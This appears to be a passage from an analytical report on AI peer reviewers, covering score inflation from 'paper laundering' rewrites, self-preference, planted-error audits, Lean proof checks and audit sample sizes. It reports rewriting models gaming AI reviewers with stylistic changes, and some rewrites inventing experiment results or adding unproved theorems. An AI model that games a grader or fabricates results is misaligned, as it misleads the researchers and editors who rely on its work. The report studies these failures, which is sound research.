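The inflation depended on what was in the judge's context. Another copy of GPT-3.5, shown one essay at a time and none of the earlier exchange, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap also lost statistical significance when the judge and the writer were shown different numbers of earlier drafts, though with so few essays the test could have missed a modest gap. Starting each review with a fresh copy of the model is an easy precaution, but it can't remove a preference the model has regardless of context.

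### One rewrite of sixty papers

Baumann and colleagues tested *paper laundering*, their term for automatically rewriting a scientific paper to raise an AI reviewer's score without improving the science. They gave a model a paper's source text and an AI review of it, and asked for a version that would score higher. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. They used 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. Four sets of instructions, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5) made 24 combinations.

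Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on the ten-point scale. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because the papers were not chosen for their low scores, so random errors would have lowered about as many scores as they raised. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Baumann and colleagues see this as a sign of self-preference, but they tested no rewrites by Claude, so Claude's scores may move less whichever model does the rewriting.

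It is less clear how much of the gain was undeserved. The rewrites added many hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and emphatic ones, such as "robust". Baumann and colleagues read five rewrites, picked at random from those that had gained at least a point, and found mostly changes of style. One, however, included accuracy figures from an invented experiment, and another added a theorem without a proof. Such additions don't deserve a higher score, but other changes, such as a clearer account of a paper's contribution, could, since ICLR asks reviewers to consider clarity.

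Baumann and colleagues report no human ratings of the rewritten papers, so their experiment can't show whether the rewrites were better written or just flattered the reviewer. GPT-5.1 made the same objection when they had it review a draft of their own paper, which it rated 8 out of 10. Collecting human ratings would be affordable. If ratings of the same paper have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, detecting a gain of 0.45 would take about 150 papers with one blinded rating of each version, or about 50 papers with three.

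The rewritten papers also became more alike. The average embedding similarity between two papers' abstracts and introductions rose from 0.497 to 0.529. Baumann and colleagues say this covers all 6,903 pairs among their 60 papers, but 60 papers make only 1,770 pairs (60 × 59 / 2). The larger figure is the number of pairs among 118 texts, and they don't explain where the other 58 came from. The significance test also treats the pairs as independent, although each text appears in many of them, so the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-value suggests.

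The rise in similarity is probably real, because if the changes were roughly normally distributed, the reported effect size implies that about 85% of pairs became more similar. But the reviewer may not have caused it. Two related models rewrote every paper under similar instructions, which would probably make the papers more alike even without a reviewer. A comparison with rewrites that ignored the reviews would show how much the reviewer adds.

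### Ten rounds with a control group

In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) ran a larger test on 984 papers submitted to the main reviewing system for language-processing conferences, about a third of which were rejected. Each paper went through ten rounds of review and editing. The same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B, did both the reviewing and the editing, and scored papers from 1 to 5. As a control, it also reviewed the unedited papers repeatedly.

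| Edits allowed | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 25.3% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Anything, including invented results | 28.5% | 35.9% | 35.6% |
| Cosmetic changes only | 22.4% | 41.7% | 36.0% |

In the study, 36% of papers scored higher after cosmetic edits, but 27% scored higher with no edits, so the edits increased that share by only nine percentage points. The share that scored lower was six percentage points smaller with the edits. Rejected papers gained more than accepted ones.

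Hatzel and colleagues adapted the instructions from Baumann and colleagues, removing the parts that could lead to more than cosmetic changes. The adapted instructions had a very small effect that did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from added content, real or invented. The two experiments also used different models, papers and rating scales, any of which could explain the difference.

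Allowing the editor model to invent results helped no more than limiting it to cosmetic edits. The model rarely invented results and mostly added details about methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training limited how often it invented results, or that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper and the reviewer noticed. They had no human ratings of the edited papers either, and call for a study to collect them.

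The reviewer's advice may matter less than the rewriting itself. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), second rewrites guided by a review did not consistently score higher than those done without one, and the gains shrank after the second pass. This would make sense if models already write in a way that AI reviewers score highly. In the same study, low initial scores tended to rise after rewriting and high ones tended to fall, though chance alone would produce some of that pattern.

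### Revising the experiments as well as the text

A reviser that can run code has more ways to answer a complaint. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, gave a research agent 30 ICLR papers (25 rejected and five borderline acceptances) and their code. Over five rounds, the agent could add comparisons, run new experiments and rewrite the paper, but it was not allowed to change the central contribution. An AI reviewer read each version without seeing earlier drafts or scores. The process took about nine hours and cost $65 per paper.

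The experiment compared three sources of guidance. In one condition, the agent started from the original human reviews and then followed the AI reviewer. In another, it followed the AI reviewer from the start. In the third, it received in every round the same general request to criticize its own work. Papers in the two conditions with an AI reviewer ended with nearly the same average score, and both groups improved more than the papers revised through self-criticism.

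The reviewer that guided the agent also awarded the scores, which weakens the comparison. Vats and colleagues therefore had a separate system that never advised the agent, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, score the papers that started from human reviews. The guiding reviewer's average score rose from 5.37 to 6.53, and the Stanford reviewer's rose from 5.50 to 6.15. But the Stanford reviewer did not score the other two conditions, so nobody knows whether an independent reviewer would also have preferred guided revision to self-criticism.

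Both gains compare the original with each paper's best revision, not its last. Detailed results for ten randomly chosen papers show how much this matters:

| Version | Average score from the guiding reviewer, ten papers |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 |
| Revision 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

For these papers, the gain is 1.3 points using the best revision but only 0.5 using the last. One paper first scored 5, and its revisions scored 3, 6, 4, 5 and 5. The five scores for a paper had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, and the best of five random scores with that spread averages about 1.25 points above their mean. Choosing the best version could therefore produce a gain as large as the reported 1.16 points even if the papers had not improved. Later rounds score higher on average, but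 ten papers are too few to measure that improvement precisely.

The content of some revisions is better evidence than the scores that they were real improvements. One paper studied hidden triggers that sabotage image models. The revised version showed that, of a total drop of 76% in image quality, 30 percentage points came from the trigger simply covering part of the picture and 46 came from the attack. An author could not have separated these two effects by changing the wording.

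According to Vats and colleagues, the agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. This was partly because the agent was instructed not to change the central contribution, but better execution also rarely persuaded the reviewer to drop its objections to novelty. Vats and colleagues found that 14 of the 17 novelty objections remaining at the end cited earlier work, all of it real and relevant. These objections persisted more than those in Li and colleagues' simulation, where reviewers dropped complaints that revisions had not addressed.

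### What agreement with an outside reviewer shows

The rise in Stanford's scores suggests that the agent did more than satisfy one reviewer's peculiar tastes. Vats and colleagues go further and take it as evidence that the papers really improved. But a gain in an outside reviewer's score has several possible parts:

outside gain = change in quality + change in traits both reviewers like + luck

The guiding reviewer's gain also includes points from changes that raise only that reviewer's scores. If the two systems used their scales the same way and luck played no part, at most 0.65 of the 1.16 points could come from better quality, and some of the 0.65 could come from shared biases. Like other language models, the two reviewers probably share some biases, so the second is a useful control but not an independent check.

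The same question applies to Fujimura's research agents. A Claude reviewer criticized each of their five first drafts, the agent revised it once, and two outside models scored the final papers on ICLR's scale. Gemini 4 Argon gave an average of 5.4 and Muse Wonder 4.1. All three reviewers rated correctness fairly high and novelty, generality and clarity low.

The matching pattern makes it less likely that the Claude reviewer's criticisms were specific to one model family. It doesn't show that the criticisms were right, because all three models could share standards and they scored the papers on the same six qualities. It also doesn't show that the revisions helped, because the Claude reviewer reviewed only the first drafts and the outside models reviewed only the final versions. The outside models also differed on individual papers. Gemini gave one paper 6 and recommended minor revisions,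 while Muse gave it 4 and recommended rejection in one of its two reviews. Fujimura plans a separate human evaluation.

One human reader scored five bioinformatics papers written by another system, *Prompt-to-Paper* (2026), and gave them an average of 7.0 out of 10, close to the AI reviewer's 7.39. The reader flagged all five for poor readability and found invented or empty citations in the two weakest. One reader and five papers are weak evidence about the AI reviewer, but they show how similar averages can leave out problems an editor would want to know about.

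### Changing tastes at a real conference

If authors write for AI reviewers, papers at real conferences should gradually acquire the traits those reviewers like. Comparing old and new reviews isn't enough to show this, because both the papers and the reviewers change. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) separates the two changes using an existing collection of 81,850 AI reviews of ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025, all generated in early 2025 with one model family and one prompt. The AI reviewer's standards were the same for every year's papers, so Zheng could use its reviews as a fixed baseline for 124,615 human reviews.

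The main trait was complex wording, meaning nontechnical words of three or more syllables in the abstract. The table shows how many standard deviations a paper's rating rose when complex wording rose by one standard deviation and other measured features of the text stayed the same.

| Conference year | Human reviewers | Fixed AI reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
| 2019 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
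| 2020 | 0.018 | 0.101 |
| 2021 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| 2022 | 0.080 | 0.113 |
| 2023 | 0.015 | 0.071 |
| 2024 | 0.024 | 0.063 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | 0.082 |

Over these years, the average amount of complex wording in abstracts rose by about a third, mostly from 2024 on. Human reviewers stopped rewarding it, but the AI reviewer kept rewarding it. Zheng repeated the analysis with 40 random word lists and found no comparable decline for any of them. Zheng argues that elaborate prose stopped being valued as a sign of effort once a chatbot could produce it, though a change of taste would produce the same pattern.

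The timing doesn't fit this explanation well. Human reviewers' preference had already fallen to 0.018 in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and then partly recovered. Zheng dates the change mainly to after 2022, because the decline relative to the AI reviewer was not statistically significant from 2018 to 2021. But the estimated decline in that period, 0.0129 a year, was slightly steeper than the 0.0100 for all eight years. It wasn't significant because the early conferences were small, which made the estimate imprecise. The decline may therefore have started before chatbots.

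The AI reviewer's higher scores for complex wording are more relevant to drift. In 2023–2025, moving an abstract from the middle of the range to the top tenth for complex wording raised the AI reviewer's score by 0.094 standard deviations and human scores by 0.002. This advantage is small, but authors could gain it with every submission by changing only their wording. An organizer who checked only the correlation between AI and human ratings would not have noticed the difference, because the correlation was 0.245, about as high as it often is between two human reviewers.

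The study doesn't show that authors were writing for AI reviewers. Many authors use chatbots to write, which would change the wording of abstracts even if every reviewer were human. The study also covers only one conference and one AI reviewer. It measured wording only in abstracts, while the AI reviewer read whole papers, often in versions revised after the human reviews.

Zheng also lists seven findings that failed further tests. Numbers in an abstract seemed to help a paper, but the search was counting names such as GPT-4o. Reviewers seemed to give lower scores to papers that used promotional language or words typical of AI writing, but 72% of the words on the promotional list and three-quarters of those on the AI list were ordinary vocabulary. The words that were distinctive of AI became more than seven times as common, with no detectable effect on human scores.

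## Outside checks on a model-graded pipeline

The fourth premise of the argument for drift is that nothing outside the loop corrects the judge's verdicts. Adding a test or a person to the pipeline makes that premise false only if the check draws on something other than a model's opinion, affects which work the pipeline keeps, and bears on the trait that is drifting. Software tests, for example, can stop a generator from learning to write broken code, but not from learning to write long-winded comments. A jury of models doesn't qualify, because its members can share a bias, as they did in Yue and Vance's experiment.

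The table lists five outside checks, roughly from the most certain to the least.

| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether that statement is the intended one, and whether it matters |
| Software test | The program works on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and qualities such as readability |
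| Planted error | The judge noticed a known mistake | Whether it notices natural mistakes |
| Experiment | The result occurred under these conditions | Whether it would recur elsewhere, and why it occurred |
| Blinded human grade | A person who didn't know the author rated the work this highly | Whether that person was right |

An experiment is less conclusive than a proof but can be more useful, since only an experiment can show whether a drug works. Of the five checks, only planted errors test the judge instead of the work.

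### What a proof checker settles

OpenAI's release of mathematics papers in October 2026 shows both the value and the limits of the strongest check. On October 6, the company published 722 manuscripts produced by an internal model, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). They covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suspects that people will find more errors.

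About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that the three withdrawn manuscripts did not. That alone is weak evidence for proof checking, because a single error would be in a manuscript without code more than half the time by chance. The way the checker works is a better reason for confidence.

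A Lean user writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from axioms, definitions or results it has already accepted. If a sign error breaks a step, the kernel rejects the proof. The accompanying prose doesn't affect the result, so a generator can't get more proofs accepted by sounding more persuasive or confident.

But the kernel doesn't check whether the code states the theorem the paper announces. Xena Project illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean will reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. If the code covered only exponents divisible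 by 4, a case Fermat proved, Lean would accept the proof without any sign that most of the theorem was missing.

About 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. Xena Project has no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail, but as of November nobody had run them systematically.

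Checking a statement can be a lot of work. Human experts have checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but stating the Hodge conjecture takes more than 10,000 further lines. The company Axiom used Lean to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library. Xena Project knew of nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully, and considers the proof itself the best evidence that they are right. A wrong list of groups would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof gives less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

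The Riemann hypothesis is simpler in this respect because Mathlib already contains a statement of it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the Lean community's announcement that it had full confidence in the November proof.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small audit of the website's own 26 Lean files, using Xena Project's four questions: does the code state the announced result, does it compile, does it use only the stated axioms, and does a second kernel accept it? The last question matters because Lean's kernel has had a bug. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

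A proof checker also can't tell an important theorem from a trivial one. In OpenAI's release, much of that judgment came from mathematicians, who had for decades considered problems such as Lech's conjecture worth solving. A pipeline that chose its own questions, as Fujimura's did, would lose this guidance and could produce many correct but unimportant theorems.

### Testing the judge with planted errors

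Most papers can't be reduced to a formal proof, but developers can still test an AI reviewer on papers with known faults. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes such a test for a system of models that writes and checks its own papers. The researchers took a finished paper and swapped some references so that sentences cited papers that didn't support them. They also broadened some claims, for example changing "not significant at 20% noise" to "significant at every noise rate". They then ran the system's auditor again, knowing what it should find.

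In its full comparison, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers and tested twelve reviewing systems. The systems found between about 1% and 81% of the errors. Given the same one-sentence request to review the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3%.

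Models didn't always use the tools they were given. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, ran no scripts on the astrophysics papers when the researchers simply asked for a referee report. With detailed instructions it ran many, but it still never downloaded a cited paper, and it found 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which has to read the cited papers, found 46.7%. Requiring this reading gave no advantage on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models already had more knowledge of that literature. But when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, the pipeline should require it to check.

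Planted errors measure only what a judge misses, so the researchers also counted false alarms on unaltered copies. Most systems had a false alarm rate below 10%. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. However, Skepthical, one of the competing systems, helped set the standard for these objections, because its own mathematics module assessed them.

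In October, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) published a larger benchmark in *Beyond Imitation*. A model mapped each of 257 conference papers as a network of claims, evidence and methods. The team then contradicted one point at each distance from the paper's main claims, producing 1,164 altered papers with one contradiction each. Their reviewing system wrote four reviews of each altered paper. When the contradiction was in a main claim, at least one of the four reviews caught it more than 70% of the time. That was about four times the rate of the next best system, though part of the lead came from using Claude instead of an OpenAI model. All the systems generally caught fewer of the contradictions that were further from the main claims.

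Another model checked whether each review had found the contradiction. In tests, it recognized 86.8% of correct detections and almost never credited a review with finding an error that wasn't there, so the published detection rates are probably a little low.

Real mistakes were much harder to find. When Teo and colleagues tested the system on papers that authors had withdrawn because of errors, it raised a problem similar to the author's stated reason in 26% of cases, and exactly that problem in 16%. Most of these papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewing systems were designed for machine learning. The system analyses at most ten pages of main text in depth, so it may not have reached some of the errors.

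This gap matters to anyone who uses planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose a reviewer finds 30 real errors in a batch of papers. The batch contains about 43 real errors if the reviewer catches 70% of them, the same rate as for planted errors, but about 115 if it catches only 26%.

Human reviewers may be no better at finding flaws. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found an inserted flaw.

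Planted flaws can also test judgments that are less clear-cut than whether an equation is right. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) planted 783 flaws of five kinds in papers from the 2025 AAAI conference. They compared reviews produced by a single request with reviews from a system that examines each area separately, then drafts, criticizes and revises its review.

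| Area of the planted flaw | Found with a single request | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |

Both methods were weakest at finding flaws in significance, which fits the earlier evidence that models judge importance poorly. The stage devoted to significance found 53% of these flaws, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system left out some flaws it had already found.

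### How much human grading an audit needs

Planted errors can't show whether a judge overrates a certain style of paper. An organizer can investigate that with pairs of papers that differ in the suspect trait, such as originals and versions that a model has rewritten. The AI judge scores both papers in each pair, and so does a person who doesn't know which is which. For each pair:

d = gap between the judge's two scores − gap between the person's two scores

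If d averages 0.3, the judge favours the trait by 0.3 points more than people do. The number of pairs needed to detect a bias b is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / b)²

Here s is the standard deviation of d. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real bias. With a bias of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the audit needs 7.84 × 25, or about 196 pairs. Detecting a bias half that size would take four times as many pairs.

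| Bias to detect, in points | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 |
| 0.3 | 196 |
| 0.2 | 440 |
| 0.1 | 1,770 |

With one grader per pair, 196 pairs mean 392 readings. A large conference could afford that, since ICML alone received 24,661 submissions in 2026.

The graders don't need to be consistent. A bias of 0.3 is almost impossible to detect in a single pair, because d would be positive about 58% of the time instead of 50%. Over many pairs, though, the graders' random errors mostly cancel out while the bias remains. With 196 pairs, the average has a standard error of 1.5 / √196, or about 0.11, so people who disagree as much as conference reviewers do can measure a bias that none of them would notice alone. Additional grades are usually more useful on new pairs than on old ones, because new pairs also average out differences between papers.

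An audit of a repeated loop can save work by comparing rounds that are far apart. If each round adds 0.1 points of bias, detecting the change from one round takes about 1,770 pairs. Detecting the change over ten rounds, after the bias has grown by a full point, takes about 18 pairs. The organizer has to save samples from the first round and mix them with the later ones so that graders can't tell them apart. However, the pipeline will have been drifting for ten rounds by the time of the comparison.

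A larger sample doesn't remove a bias that people share with the judge. If the judge overrates long papers by 0.5 points and people overrate them by 0.3, d will average 0.2 however many pairs they grade. If both overrate long papers by 0.5, the audit will find nothing. This is a realistic risk. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which length strongly influenced people's ratings of peer reviews. Researchers can test the judge for length bias without relying on human ratings by padding a paper without adding content. Any increase in the judge's score is then an error, because the padding deserves no credit.

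### When people see what the model wrote

The calculation assumes that graders form their opinions independently of the AI judge. If they saw its scores and moved 30% of the way towards them, a bias of 0.3 would look like 0.21, and grading more pairs wouldn't correct the estimate.

An AI review's influence on a human reviewer isn't always harmful. If the AI review points out an error on page 6 and the reviewer confirms it by reading page 6, the reviewer's verdict is based on the paper. But if the reviewer lowers the score only because the AI review was negative, the pipeline counts the model's opinion twice. Three conferences have tried different forms of AI assistance, and their results give some evidence of how independent the human reviewers remained.

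At ICLR in 2025, the AI system commented on people's reviews rather than on the papers. Thakkar and colleagues randomly chose 22,467 of 44,831 reviews for feedback from a system built on Claude. It checked the reviews for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system had no access to the reviewers' scores, and only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could read its comments.

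Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% changed their review, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The first figure leaves out 3,521 reviews that were selected for feedback but got none, mostly because they didn't need any. Even if none of those changed, the rate would be 22.4%, so the feedback had an effect. Two researchers who didn't know which version came first preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 cases, but Thakkar and colleagues chose those cases from reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions.

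The feedback didn't significantly change average scores or acceptance rates. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. With about a third of the papers in the control group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so a modest effect on acceptance is still possible. The trial shows that AI can help people write clearer reviews without a large effect on decisions, but it didn't test what happens when a model gives its own opinion of a paper.

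AAAI's AI reviews for its 2026 conference went further by assessing the papers themselves. Each review cost less than a dollar and contained no scores or recommendations. At least two people also reviewed every paper, and reviewers and area chairs could read the AI review before the final decisions.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs. Among the reviewers and chairs who answered questions about the AI reviews, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. While 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, 55.6% said that it hadn't.

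A small influence on each person can still affect many papers. If four people handle a paper and each has a 13.8% chance of changing their view, at least one will do so for 45% of papers. The true share would be lower if the changes were concentrated on the same papers. People may also fail to notice that a review has influenced them, and those who answered the survey may not be typical. Every paper received an AI review, so there was no control group to show how many decisions the reviews changed.

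In its 2026 experiment, ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to its conservative or permissive policy on AI use. The conservative policy banned language models, while the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge papers or draft reviews. The acceptance rate was 27.0% under the conservative policy and 26.5% under the permissive one, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7.7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher.

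Many reviewers broke the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, as did 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. If these answers are typical, the policies changed the share of reviewers using AI by 69 percentage points, so the average effect of using it would be about 1.4 times the effect of the policy, which is still very small for scores and decisions. But 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy also reported using AI in a way that it prohibited.

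Organizers can't assume that a person's review is free of a model's opinion. Detection software classed only 52.2% of the reviews written under ICML's ban on AI use as human-written, though such software often mistakes polished human writing for a model's. ICML also marked the papers' PDF files in a way that could reveal when a reviewer had given one to a model. Baumann and colleagues report that the organizers flagged about 1% of all reviews and rejected 497 papers as a penalty. For an audit, supervising the human graders would be safer than relying on their promise not to use AI.

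Similar average scores also don't show that reviewers remained independent. AI could lead many reviewers to overrate one kind of paper and underrate another, which would make their errors more alike without changing the average. *Beyond Final Decisions* (2026) cites NeurIPS's own AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment for 2026. A trial could measure independence directly by planting a false criticism in some AI reviews of old papers, then counting how often people repeated it. A control group that saw no AI review would show how often people make the same mistake on their own. Because the papers are old, the trial wouldn't affect any author's chance of acceptance.
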